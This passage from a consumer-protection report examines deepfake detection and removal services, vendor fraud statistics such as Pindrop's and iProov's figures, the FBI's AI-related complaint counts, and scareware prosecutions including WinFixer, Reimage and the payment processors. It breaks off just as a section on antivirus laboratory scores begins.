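The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lists' vector lengths keeps the similarity between −1 and 1, and anything above a chosen threshold counts as a match. A good face swap is easy to match because it is meant to look like the customer. Voice matching works similarly, using recordings instead of pictures.

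Here too, false matches can outnumber correct ones because the targets are rare. Suppose a service scans 50 million faces, 20 of them in fakes of the customer. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches one stranger in a million. The customer gets 18 correct matches and about 50 strangers, plus any genuine photographs of themselves. They can sort the list in a few minutes because people recognize their own face and usually know whether they ever posed for a picture. Customers of a deepfake detector can't check a video of someone else this way. But the customer of the scanning service still can't see the two fakes it missed, or any in private chats and closed groups beyond its reach.

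To run the search, the company needs reference pictures and, for voice matching, recordings. It may also need proof of identity, so that a stalker can't search for somebody else, and permission to send removal requests in the customer's name. Anyone who stole all of this would be well equipped to impersonate the customer, who can't replace a face the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. LifeLock's settlement over its handling of customer data is a reason to ask how long a company keeps this material and whether it uses any of it to train other products.

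Removal rates need the same scrutiny as detector accuracy. If 100 copies of a fake are online and a service finds 60 and removes 57, it can truthfully advertise a 95 percent removal rate while 43 copies remain. Victims need to know what share of all copies, including new uploads, are gone after a month. Only a test with planted copies could measure that properly, because otherwise nobody knows how many copies exist.

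### Free routes to removal

YouTube searches for fakes of its creators' faces for free. In October 2025, it opened this tool, called likeness detection, to a wide group of creators, who enrolled with a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube shows them the matches, and they can ask it to remove a video, though it may leave parody online. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that the company was adding voice matching to make the results more accurate. YouTube can check videos as people upload them, which no outside service can do. But it searches only its own site, and it built the tool for creators, not for people who have never posted a video.

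StopNCII, run by a British charity, helps adults when someone has shared or threatens to share intimate images of them, including fakes. The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which calculates a hash, a short code that represents the picture, and sends only the hash to StopNCII. Participating companies compare it with the hashes of pictures on their services and remove matches that break their rules. This is far more private than giving a company reference photographs, because the victim doesn't have to show the picture to anyone.

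A hash identifies only one picture and close copies of it. If the abuser generates a new fake of the same person, its hash will be different, and the victim needs a copy before they can report it. Face matching could find the new fake without a copy. A victim whose abuser keeps producing new images may therefore get something from a paid search that StopNCII cannot provide, but a victim with one known image probably doesn't need to pay.

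In the United States, victims also have a legal right to removal. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person, whether real or faked with AI, without their consent. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim, or someone they authorize, must identify the image, state in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication, and sign the request. The FTC can act against platforms that fail to comply.

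The 48-hour duty weakens one reason to pay for removal, because a paying customer's request has no more legal force than a free one. A service can still save a victim from searching through pages of abuse and filling in dozens of forms, which some people will value highly. The law doesn't cover fakes that aren't intimate, such as a clip in which a teacher appears to insult a pupil or an advertisement that uses a doctor's cloned voice to sell pills. Victims of these fakes have to rely on each platform's own rules or on other laws. The law also exempts email services, and a website run from a country that ignores American regulators may leave the image up.

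## Who counts deepfake fraud

Companies that sell detectors and identity protection publish many of the best-known statistics on deepfake fraud. The best public count comes from the FBI, whose Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. The FBI first published separate figures on AI in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

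### The FBI's count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 "AI related" complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The table shows some of the main types, with averages calculated from the totals.

| Type of AI-related complaint | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
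| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence scams, including "distress" calls | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |

Investment fraud accounts for a fifth of the AI-related complaints and 71 percent of the $893 million in losses. The FBI attributes just over $5 million, less than 1 percent of the total, to family-emergency calls, and its wording leaves open whether all of the callers used a cloned voice. Yet AARP, the organization for older Americans, mentions these calls first when it explains what the total includes.

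Counting dollar losses also misses most of the harm from sexual deepfakes. Extortion and harassment make up 11 percent of the AI-related complaints but only half a percent of the losses, and the FBI doesn't say how many of these cases involved a fake image of the victim.

The crime types in the FBI's table don't add up to its AI total. They sum to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million unexplained. This is odd, because the FBI says the AI label becomes available only after someone selects a crime type.

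### What "AI related" means

A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It doesn't have to involve a deepfake, and nobody has to show that the scammer used AI. The label can cover romance messages written by a chatbot, for example. It could also cover a fraudulent investment site that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if people wrote the whole site. The FBI says investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't divide the $632 million between the two uses.

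The total may still be too low, because victims who never noticed the AI will not mention it. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where total losses exceeded $8.6 billion. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* concludes that the count almost certainly understates AI's role, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". It is probably a floor for fraud involving any AI, but not necessarily for deepfake fraud, because an unknown share of the $893 million involved no deepfakes. Some victims may also be mistaken, since someone fooled by a human impersonator over a bad phone line can easily conclude afterward that the voice was cloned.

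There is no figure for 2024, so the FBI's count cannot yet show how fast AI fraud is growing. Next year's count of complaints that mention AI could rise simply because more people have heard of voice cloning.

The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to account for victims who don't report fraud. A 2017 government survey found that about 14 percent of fraud victims report to law enforcement, so the federation multiplies the FBI's totals by 7.1 and estimates AI-related losses at $6.3 billion. It considers this estimate conservative because some studies find that only 4 or 5 percent of victims report.

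The multiplication works only if victims who don't report their losses lost as much, on average, as those who do. Suppose that 14 of 100 victims report losses of $50,000 each, while the other 86 lost $2,000 each and don't report it. The true total is $872,000, only 1.25 times the reported $700,000, but the multiplier would give almost $5 million. The federation sells no security software, but it is suing Meta over scam advertisements and has its own reason to prefer a large number.

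### Pindrop's 1,300 percent

Pindrop sells voice authentication and deepfake detection to call centers, many of them at banks and insurers. According to its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), deepfake attacks rose by more than 1,300 percent in a year, from one every two days to seven a day, which is a 14-fold increase and matches the percentage. But Pindrop's press release (2025) gives the same percentage for a rise from "one per month to seven per day", which would be nearly 21,000 percent, so the press release is almost certainly wrong. Neither version makes clear whether the seven attacks a day are the figure for a typical customer or the total for all customers.

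Pindrop's documents contain several other growth rates for 2024:

| What Pindrop compared | From | To | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake attacks a day, year on year | 0.5 | 7 | 1,300% |
| "Non-live" share of calls, first quarter against the full year | 0.12% | 0.94% | 680% |
| "Non-live" share of calls, first quarter against fourth | 0.12% | 2.11% | About 1,660% (calculated) |
| "Non-live" share at four financial firms, year on year | Varies | Varies | 354% on average |
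| Synthetic voices' share of calls, first quarter against fourth | Not given | 0.33% | 173% |

*New Report* (Fitzgerald, 2025), Pindrop's own summary, uses the 680 percent figure, which compares one quarter with a year that includes that quarter. The 173 percent rise, to 0.33 percent, implies a starting point of 0.12 percent, which is Pindrop's first-quarter figure for synthetic voices and replayed recordings combined. If Pindrop used that as the base, synthetic voices grew faster than it says. But Pindrop also gives 0.33 percent as the share for the whole year, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

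"Non-live" covers both synthetic voices and replays, with about two replays for every synthetic voice. Pindrop acknowledges that some replays may be a television or radio in the background, and that some callers have good reasons to use a synthetic voice, such as a disability.

Machine voices, synthetic or replayed, accounted for 0.90 percent of the fraud that Pindrop confirmed in 2024, a more useful figure that gets much less attention. The rest, as far as Pindrop could tell, involved live human voices. Pindrop found fraud in one call in 599, so roughly one call in 67,000 was fraud with a machine voice. Machine voices were about as common among all calls (0.94 percent), which gives no sign that a machine voice made a call more likely to be fraudulent. This comparison is rough because the fraud figure covers only the part of a call that a human agent handles.

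Part of the rise may come from better detection. Pindrop trained its detector on 120 speech generators in 2023 and 500 in 2024. A detector that recognizes more generators will find more fakes even if scammers make no more of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports Pindrop's finding that AI-enabled fraud rose 1,210 percent in 2025, while traditional fraud rose 195 percent. These percentages don't show how common each kind of fraud is. If a bank had 10,000 fraud attempts in 2024, with machine voices in 90 of them (the share Pindrop reported for that year), those growth rates would add about 1,100 AI-enabled attempts and 19,300 traditional ones. AI would then account for about 4 percent of all attempts.

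All of these calls went to companies. A detector on a customer's laptop would not have heard any of them.

### Attempts and detections

Gen's count of 159,378 deepfake scams in the last quarter of 2025 is closer to a household's experience, because Gen found them on its customers' machines. Avast published the number while announcing its new Deepfake Guard. Antivirus companies also count the fake shops and other scam pages they block, often in the millions. Dividing the deepfake count by that number would give a poor estimate of deepfakes' share of all scams, because a web page filter can run on nearly every customer's device, while deepfake scanning needs a suitable computer, a supported site and a supported language. The units also differ, since one person can load a scam page several times in a minute, and a video that 1,000 people watch could count once or 1,000 times.

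The division could give a number that is too high or too low. If deepfake scanning ran on one in 100 of the machines that had the web filter (an invented figure), the full number might be nearer 16 million. But owners of new PCs may watch different videos from everyone else, and nobody outside Gen knows how many of the 159,378 flagged videos were scams.

Companies that check identities for banks mostly count attempts. These include cases where a fraudster holds a fake face up to a bank's camera and is rejected, so nobody loses anything. Onfido, one of these companies, said that a deepfake attack happened every five minutes in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Can you detect these deepfakes?* (2025). That is about 105,000 a year, but nobody can say whether such attacks are common or rare without knowing the number of identity checks. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to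 Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) covers a projection by Shufti, another identity-checking company, that also starts from attempts.

Sellers also quote one another. Pindrop's report includes iProov's figure of a 704 percent rise in face swaps and an estimate from Signicat, a digital identity company, that AI drives 42.5 percent of fraud attempts in the financial industry. Well after these figures, Pindrop states that machine voices, a much narrower category than Signicat's, made up 0.90 percent of the fraud it confirmed.

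Pindrop also repeats a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, more than triple the 2023 level. That implies a 2023 level of about $13 billion, close to the $12.5 billion the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind. The $40 billion therefore appears to be a forecast of all fraud, with AI as the reason for the increase, and isn't comparable to the FBI's $893 million figure for AI fraud.

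### The 0.1 percent who can spot a deepfake

iProov, which sells face verification, showed 2,000 British and American consumers a mixture of real and fake images and videos. Only 0.1 percent of them, about two people, got every item right. iProov's chief executive then described the result as "Just 0.1% of people could accurately identify the deepfakes", and The Next Web told its readers that only 0.1 percent of people can identify deepfakes. That is a different claim. Someone who gets 19 out of 20 right can plainly spot most deepfakes but would still belong to the 99.9 percent.

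The share of perfect scores depends heavily on the length of the test. If everyone has the same chance *p* of getting any one item right, and there are *n* items, then

*share with a perfect score* = *p*ⁿ

For a share of 0.1 percent, *p* is 50 percent with ten items, 71 percent with 20, and 79 percent with 30. iProov's announcement gives neither the number of items nor the average score. The online quiz that iProov released at the same time apparently had ten questions, since *It's almost impossible to spot deepfakes now, as this quiz proves* reports that its writer scored nine out of ten. If the study also used ten items, its result is what we would expect from 2,000 people tossing coins. That would reflect poorly on human judgment, but the two people with perfect scores might simply have been lucky.

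Another seller's quiz shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Veriff, which also verifies identities, released a 12-item quiz alongside its own deepfakes report and reported an average score of 55 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz*. By the formula, 0.08 percent of people would get a perfect score at that accuracy. Veriff could have announced that fewer than one person in 1,000 can spot a deepfake, but it reported the average, which is far more informative.

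Which? has no detector to sell, but it also reported the share of people with perfect scores. It made two deepfake videos, added two real ones, and showed 514 British adults three of the four. Seventy percent made at least one mistake. A 30 percent rate of perfect scores implies an accuracy of about 67 percent per video, which is clearly better than guessing. At that accuracy, fewer than 2 percent of the same people would get a perfect score on ten similar videos.

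These tests support the sellers' basic point that many people are bad at judging fakes by eye. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because a real scam includes a request for money, which can make viewers suspicious even if they notice nothing wrong with the face.

### How one answer becomes $13 billion

Some estimates of fraud losses come from surveying a sample of people about how much they lost and scaling the answers up to the whole population. Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that such estimates can depend almost entirely on a handful of answers.

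Suppose a survey of 2,000 people represents 260 million American adults, so each respondent stands for 130,000. Twenty respondents say they each lost $1,000 to a deepfake scam, which scales up to $2.6 billion. One more respondent reports a loss of $100,000, which adds $13 billion. The estimate is now $15.6 billion, and five-sixths of it comes from one person. If that person really lost $10,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $3.9 billion.

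A single answer can distort a survey's estimate of fraud losses, because the amount a person can report has no upper limit. In an opinion poll of 2,000 people, by contrast, one wrong answer changes the share who say yes by only a twentieth of a percentage point. A few victims also account for most of the money lost to fraud, so a sample of ordinary size may contain one very large loss or none at all.

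Mistakes also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. If one adult in 200 has lost money to a deepfake, a survey of 2,000 adults should find ten victims. But if 1 percent of the others wrongly say they lost money this way, perhaps because they blame a deepfake for an ordinary scam, the survey adds about 20 false victims. Two-thirds of the people it counts as victims would then not have lost money to a deepfake.

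Pindrop's report repeats the results of a survey of this kind by the company IPX 1031, in which 30 percent of American respondents said they had been scammed, with an average loss of $1,600. Applied to 260 million adults, those figures come to about $125 billion, six times the losses people reported to the FBI for all internet crime in 2025. Perhaps most victims never contact the FBI, or the losses cover more than a year, or a few large answers raised the average. A median, or the total without the five largest answers, would help readers tell these explanations apart.

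The FBI's figures have a milder version of the problem. A few huge losses can also dominate its total, but each comes from a complaint, and the FBI does not multiply it by 130,000. Its analysts also review and adjust losses where appropriate and try to remove duplicates.

### What the sellers gain and what only they can see

A company that sells protection gains when the threat looks large, and it usually decides what to count, which months to compare and which result to put in the headline. It can mislead without publishing anything false. Pindrop's 1,300 percent and 0.90 percent figures appear in the same document, but only the 1,300 percent made the press release's headline. iProov ends its announcement by recommending face verification with a check that the person is live, which iProov sells, and nearly every page of Pindrop's report includes an invitation to "chat with an expert".

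Sellers' figures are still useful because sellers have data that nobody else has. When a fraudster uses a synthetic voice to ask a bank for a customer's balance, the customer isn't on the line and cannot tell the FBI what the caller sounded like. Pindrop, one of the sellers, drew its figures from more than 1.2 billion calls. If the public ignored every figure from an interested party, it would know almost nothing about such attacks until money had been stolen.

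Companies that sell protection don't always exaggerate the threat. Pindrop predicted that call-center fraud would grow by 4 percent in 2024, then reported growth of 26 percent. The same report shows fraud attempts falling by 15 percent at credit unions and 26 percent at brokerages, figures that a company seeking only to alarm customers could have left out.

The threat is real. The Next Web reported that scammers used fake images of Brad Pitt and an AI-generated news presenter to take €830,000 from a French woman. The FBI, which doesn't sell detectors, warns that synthetic media is becoming easier to make and harder to detect. Choosing the most frightening of several true numbers is also a lesser offense than telling customers that their computers have infections that don't exist, as scareware sellers did.

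It makes sense to treat sellers' data as evidence but their headlines as advertising. A rise in detections on the same machines, with the same version of the detector, would be good evidence that customers are encountering more fakes. Sellers could publish this comparison without revealing anything about individual customers. They could also publish the number of calls or videos scanned and the share of warnings that were correct. To decide whether a subscription is worth its price, a household would still need to know the yearly chance of losing money to a deepfake, which no seller's figure here provides.

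The conflict of interest is sharpest at companies that supply both deepfake generators and detectors. Resemble.ai, whose detector did well in the New York Times test, also sells voice cloning. Pindrop has worked with Respeecher, which makes real-time voice-changing software, on detecting fraudulent use of such software. These arrangements have a technical benefit, because detectors often fail on generators they weren't trained on. The maker of a generator can provide as many labeled samples as training requires, even before the product goes on sale.

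A company that sells both voice generators and detectors earns money from the spread of synthetic voices and from the worry they cause. Its detector is also likely to do best on voices made by the company's own generator, which scammers can avoid. Buyers therefore need to know how well the detector recognizes voices from other companies' generators.

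## Scareware: software sold by fake warnings

Scareware sellers charged people to remove infections that their computers did not have. Buyers could not check the scan results, just as today's customers cannot check a deepfake detector's results. The FTC sued one of the largest scareware operations in 2008, and in September 2026 it was still suing companies that had allegedly helped with the same kind of scam.

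### From the advertisement to the payment

Innovative Marketing, the company behind WinFixer, Drive Cleaner and Antivirus XP, advertised on many popular websites. According to the FTC, its advertisements showed visitors a "system scan" that invariably found dangerous files. A web advertisement can't read the files on a visitor's hard drive, so the scan must have been an animation. The FTC (2011) described the supposed finds as viruses, spyware and illegal pornography. Including pornography was shrewd, because few people would ask a neighbor or a repair shop for a second opinion about it.

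The visitor then paid $40 to $60 for software to clean the computer. Paying usually made a fake antivirus program's warnings stop, so the product seemed to work. That may be one reason so few buyers complained. More than a million people bought Innovative Marketing's software, but only about 3,000 complained to the FTC, according to the law firm Ifrah Law.

Affiliates helped sellers find victims. *Dial One for Scam* (2016), a study of technical support scams, mentions networks of affiliates who earned a commission for each fake antivirus program they installed. The study describes these scams as a cross between scareware and telephone fraud. A false alert frightens the victim, and someone on the phone makes the sale.

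### Revenue, refunds and the card networks

The best figures on the business come from *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (2011), in which Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues analyzed data from the servers of three fake-antivirus operations. Together they had more than 100 million installations and earned over $130 million. Only about 2 percent of installations led to a sale, but revenue averaged a little over a dollar per installation, so the business could survive on that low sales rate.

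Scareware sellers could not stay in business without credit cards. A cardholder who successfully disputes a charge gets the money back through a chargeback, and the card networks watch for merchants with too many chargebacks. According to the FTC's *Nuvei Complaint* (2026), until April 2025 Visa monitored merchants that had at least 100 disputes in a month if these exceeded 1 percent of their transactions (0.9 percent in some years). Merchants that didn't improve risked fines or losing their account.

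Most victims never asked for their money back. Krebs on Security (2010) obtained one gang's records, which showed that 367 of more than 2,000 victims had asked their bank or the scammers to reverse the charge. In a second wave, 163 of 1,678 victims, just under 10 percent, disputed the charge.

Suppose a seller makes 5,000 sales in a month and 150 customers are about to dispute the charge with their banks, which would be a chargeback rate of 3 percent. If the seller refunds 110 of them first, only 40 disputes remain, or 0.8 percent. The refunds cost the seller almost nothing, because it would have lost those payments anyway. The seller could instead split the sales evenly between two merchant accounts. Each account would still have a 3 percent rate but only 75 disputes, too few to trigger Visa's monitoring.

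Stone-Gross and his colleagues found that the operations granted more refunds when chargebacks rose. Some also ran sham support desks to convince buyers that the product was genuine. One spent $6,000 to $7,000 a month on this. Stone-Gross told Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money* that this was far better for the seller than dealing with chargebacks and refunds. A prompt refund or a friendly support line is therefore poor evidence that a security product works.

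### Innovative Marketing, Office Depot and Reimage

A federal court halted Innovative Marketing's scheme in December 2008 and later imposed a judgment of more than $163 million on the last defendant, Kristy Ross. Another defendant and his father gave up $8.2 million. One million buyers paying $40 to $60 each would have spent at most $60 million, far less than the judgment, so either there were many more buyers or many paid more than once.

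From at least 2009 until late 2016, Office Depot, a well-known US retail chain, offered customers a free computer check with PC Health Check, a program supplied by its partner Support.com. The program first asked whether the computer had pop-ups, slowness, virus warnings or frequent crashes, then ran what looked like a scan. The FTC alleged that if the customer or employee had ticked even one of these problems, the program reported symptoms of malware regardless of what the scan found. Repairs could cost hundreds of dollars.

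One employee told OfficeMax's management in 2012, "I cannot justify lying to a customer or being TRICKED into lying to them". The company still told staff to turn at least half of all checks into sales and paid extra commission to those who met their weekly goals, according to the FTC's account for businesses. It suspended the program only after a Seattle television station reported that shops were finding malware on brand-new computers. Office Depot paid $25 million and Support.com $10 million to settle the case, and the FTC sent 541,247 customers refunds averaging $63.35.

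Restoro and Reimage, two related companies in Cyprus, used fake alerts and phone calls to sell software. Their pop-ups imitated Microsoft Windows and urged people to scan their computers. The FTC's lawyer wrote that the scan "inevitably finds" problems, according to Courthouse News, which also reported that investigators made four undercover purchases. The software cost $27 to $58. The FTC (2024) alleged that buyers had to call a number to activate it, and that telemarketers passed off routine error messages as signs of infection. The telemarketers then said that the new software could not fix everything and offered a technician for another $199 to $499.

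The companies settled for $26 million, and in March 2025 the FTC began returning more than $25.5 million of it. Syndicated copies of Laptop Mag's *A years-long scam that began with fake Windows pop-ups* report 736,375 PayPal payments of about $35 each. Customers accepted about half of the money, $13.1 million, so the FTC mailed checks to those who had not accepted their payments. Having been deceived by a pop-up, some may have distrusted an unexpected offer of money.

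According to the FTC, Crossrider took control of Reimage's operations around 2014. Crossrider is now called Kape Technologies and is best known for its VPN services. Kape is not a defendant in the case against Nuvei.

### The payment companies

Since 2025 the FTC has pursued the companies that processed Reimage's card payments. One was Paddle, a British payment company used by thousands of software firms. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Paddle billed Reimage's customers under its own name, so a charge could appear on their statements as "PADDLE.NET". Paddle ran these charges through the same accounts as those of its honest clients, which made disputes over Reimage's charges hard for Visa and Mastercard to see. The FTC also accused Paddle of putting customers on automatically renewing plans without clearly telling them.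 Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a permanent ban on processing payments for technical support telemarketers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Paddle to pay $5 million, faces permanent ban from processing payments*.

The FTC sued Nuvei, a Canadian payment company, on September 3, 2026. It alleges that Nuvei and its predecessors spread Reimage's sales across many merchant accounts, some with nominee directors and fake European addresses. According to the FTC, Visa warned in early 2020 that Reimage was impersonating Microsoft and fined the processor, which then handled even more of Reimage's business. The agency says Reimage took more than $30 million from consumers through Nuvei between 2017 and 2023. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

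### Where the comparison with deepfake protection fails

Deepfakes are a real danger, but that alone does not distinguish sellers of deepfake protection from scareware sellers. Computer viruses were also a real danger in 2008, and WinFixer would have sold badly if they had not been. WinFixer was scareware because it made a false claim about a particular computer, which the FTC could disprove by running the scan on a machine that had nothing wrong with it.

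Sellers of deepfake protection mostly make claims about the threat in general. A seller that advertises a 1,300 percent rise in attacks may badly mislead people about their own risk, but it has not told anyone that a scammer has already reached them. Someone who buys Norton's suite after reading such a figure still gets software that examines real audio, whereas the WinFixer customer paid to remove an infection that did not exist.

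A false scan is also easier to challenge legally than an inflated growth rate. The growth rate usually has some calculation behind it, so the seller can argue about definitions for years, but there is little to dispute when a malware report was triggered by ticking a checkbox.

A company could turn a deepfake detector into scareware by adjusting its warning threshold, even if every warning came from a real analysis. It could set the threshold low for the first week of a free trial, so that new users see plenty of warnings, and raise it after they subscribe. Customers would have no way to notice, but a laboratory could find out by giving the same clips to trial and paid accounts. There is no evidence that any company does this.

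### Fake text detectors and a fake rescue service

The closest match to scareware so far is among detectors for AI-written text. In March 2026, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP tested three of them, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, on human writing in four languages. According to eNCA's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam*, all three wrongly reported that much of the text was AI-generated, even for passages from a Hungarian classic published in 1916, and they flagged nonsense text too. They then tried to sell the user a fix. JustDone offered to "humanize" the text and charged up to $9.99 for the result.

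JustDone replied that no detector is 100 percent accurate and that its free version uses a lighter model. TextGuard said that its results were accurate "within our technology". AFP also found that JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggested that their results might be scripted. The flagged nonsense is stronger evidence against the tools, because a genuine detector can also run on the user's device. Pascu and colleagues built a voice detector that runs in a browser.

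Some sellers of AI-text detection offer to fix a text whatever the detector finds. A writer for Search Engine Journal submitted an article from 2014 to one detector, which scored it 100 percent human but still offered to humanize it. The sales pitch was silly, but it wasn't scareware, because the score was right. The FTC's order against Workado, another seller of text detection, concerned an exaggerated accuracy claim, not invented results.

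A case from October 2026 is closer to the services that help people with sexual deepfakes. The FTC sued Dmitry Belkin and 12 of his companies, including Digital Forensics Corp., which sold help against "sextortion", in which a blackmailer threatens to publish a sexual picture. *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they took in at least $60 million. A first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000 and promised to stop the attack and trace the blackmailer. The FTC alleges that staff only wrote to the blackmailer from the customer's account, blocked him, and showed the customer invented chat transcripts and a location saved in advance. It also alleges that the companies then sold monitoring they never carried out.

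These customers faced a real threat, since they were already being blackmailed, but the companies allegedly exaggerated it. Belkin's telephone script suggested that someone might alter the customer's picture to add sexual acts with minors, and employees had to confirm after each call that they had used words such as "life altering". The FTC (2026) announced that a federal court has temporarily halted Digital Forensics' activities, but the court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

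No regulator or journalist appears to have documented an app that sells protection by pretending to find fake videos or cloned voices. Such an app would be cheap to make, and the same sales method already works for text detectors on the web. No published evidence suggests that Norton, McAfee or Bitdefender invents detections.

### How to recognize a scareware detector

| Warning sign | Where it has occurred | The equivalent in deepfake protection |
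|---|---|---|
| The alarm comes before any examination | Reimage's pop-ups | An advertisement says it has found fakes of you, but you never gave it a picture |
| The result doesn't depend on the input | PC Health Check, JustDone | The app calls every clip fake, including your own recordings |
| The first purchase leads to a dearer one | Reimage's technicians, Belkin's monitoring | The app finds a fake, then says that only an expert can deal with it |
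| The seller fabricates proof of success | Belkin's chat transcripts (alleged) | The service reports that a video has gone, but it is still online |

Customers can test for the second sign at home by submitting five short recordings of themselves and their family talking. A genuine detector that wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips has a one in 100,000 chance of flagging all five, if its errors are independent. They may not be, since a noisy microphone could spoil every clip, so it helps to use different phones and rooms. The test doesn't measure how many fakes the detector would miss.

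Services that search for a customer's leaked data or stolen pictures are harder to judge this way. Many people's email addresses have appeared in an old breach, so an honest free scan may find something for nearly everyone. The seller should at least show which company lost the data, when, and what the customer can do about it for free. A seller that claims to have found a deepfake should show the customer one match before asking for a card number.

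## How well antivirus software worked, and how it was tested

Unlike scareware, antivirus programs from Norton, McAfee, Trend Micro and others found real infections. They are the nearest precedent for consumer deepfake detectors. Many of the same companies sell both. Antivirus sellers also described the threat to their customers, who could not tell how much the software missed. But antivirus software has a much longer record, including studies of what it caught on ordinary people's computers.

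### Fifty laptops in Montreal

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people recruited on a Montreal campus for four months in 2011 and 2012. Each participant bought an identical Windows 7 laptop with Trend Micro's antivirus software at a discount and used it as their own. Once a month they brought it in so the researchers could look for malware the software had missed. Those who attended every session got the price of the laptop back.

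The software flagged 95 different threats on 19 of the 50 laptops, so 38 percent of the participants encountered malware that it detected. The researchers had expected far fewer. One participant accounted for 28 of the 95 threats, and at least 17 arrived on USB sticks or external drives.

The monthly inspections found 20 more suspicious items, on ten laptops. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the same study, counts all 20 as missed threats. By that count, the software caught 95 of 115 threats, or 83 percent. Two laboratories had scored Trend Micro at 98 and 99 percent for the same period.

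Much of that gap depends on what counts as a threat. Of the 20 missed items, 12 were "unwanted software" and seven were adware. These were toolbars and browser add-ons that changed the home page, redirected searches or displayed advertisements. Excluding the 12 unwanted programs raises the software's score to 92 percent. Excluding the adware as well raises it to 99 percent (95 of 96), which matches the laboratories' results. The other missed item was a fake antivirus program that shut down other software and asked for payment details.

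The researchers themselves had trouble with the definition, since their 2013 paper classed two of the 20 items as clean. Several months after the study, Trend Micro's software still flagged none of the 19 files they had managed to save. The company probably did not consider the toolbars malicious, since a slow update would not explain that result.

The 83 percent figure is also uncertain for other reasons. The researchers could count only the misses that their own tools found, so the true figure would be lower if well-hidden malware escaped those tools too. The sample of fifty people was small, and Trend Micro paid for part of the study, although the result was not very favorable to the company. The two papers also name different Trend Micro products, a home suite in 2013 and a business program in 2018.

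Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues modeled the study on a medical trial, but everyone got the same software, so there was no control group. They infer that one in three new computers would have been infected within four months without the software. This assumes that every blocked file would otherwise have infected the computer, though some people might never have opened the file. The 95 blocked threats, like Gen's count of deepfake detections, show how much the software caught, which is more than the harm it prevented.

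Participants were poor judges of the software. Those with a missed threat rated its protection 7.1 out of ten on average, compared with 7.8 from those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In 15 reports about missed threats, seven people said they had noticed nothing strange. Each month, 60 to 72 percent said a pop-up from the software comforted them because it showed that the program was working. Sellers therefore have a reason to display alerts that customers don't need.

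### Infection rates on Windows PCs

Microsoft has data on far more computers, because it distributes a malware removal tool with Windows and can count the machines that needed it. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) compares infection rates on computers with and without up-to-date antivirus software. Microsoft later reported that the infection rate was 7.1 times as high on computers that never had protection as on those that always did.

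Such ratios don't show how rare infections were. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives the rates for Windows 8 computers outside company networks, most of them probably in homes. Of those with current security software, 0.6 percent were infected, compared with 2.4 percent of those with no protection. The rate was four times as high without protection, but the difference was fewer than two computers in 100.

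Antivirus software may not explain the whole difference. People who keep it up to date probably also install other updates and download fewer pirated programs. Some malware also turns antivirus software off, so an infection can be why a computer is unprotected. The security company SurfRight found a much smaller gap among 107,435 people who scanned their computers with its product. The scans found infections on 32 percent of protected computers and 46 percent of unprotected ones. Many of those people had probably run the scan because they already suspected an infection.

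The most awkward finding for the sellers is that computers with expired antivirus software were infected almost as often as those with no protection. PC makers often installed antivirus trials that lasted 30, 60 or 90 days, and if the owner did not subscribe, the software kept running without updates. Of the computers outside company networks that Microsoft analyzed, 9.3 percent had expired software, and their infection rate was 2.2 percent. According to Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?*, Windows 8 turned on Microsoft's free protection automatically unless the computer came with another company's trial. A trial could therefore displace a free product and, once it expired, leave the owner nearly as exposed as someone with no protection.

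Microsoft's data also let researchers compare products in everyday use. In a very large study, Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, two of whom had worked at Microsoft, found that the ranking of products changed with users' age, gender and socioeconomic status. People in different groups visit different sites and download different files, so the best product for one group may not be the best for another, and a single laboratory score cannot show these differences.

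*The Company You Keep* (2013) measured infection rates on phones that were well below the "more alarmist claims" from parts of the antimalware industry and closer to Google's estimate of 0.12 percent.

### Current laboratory scores

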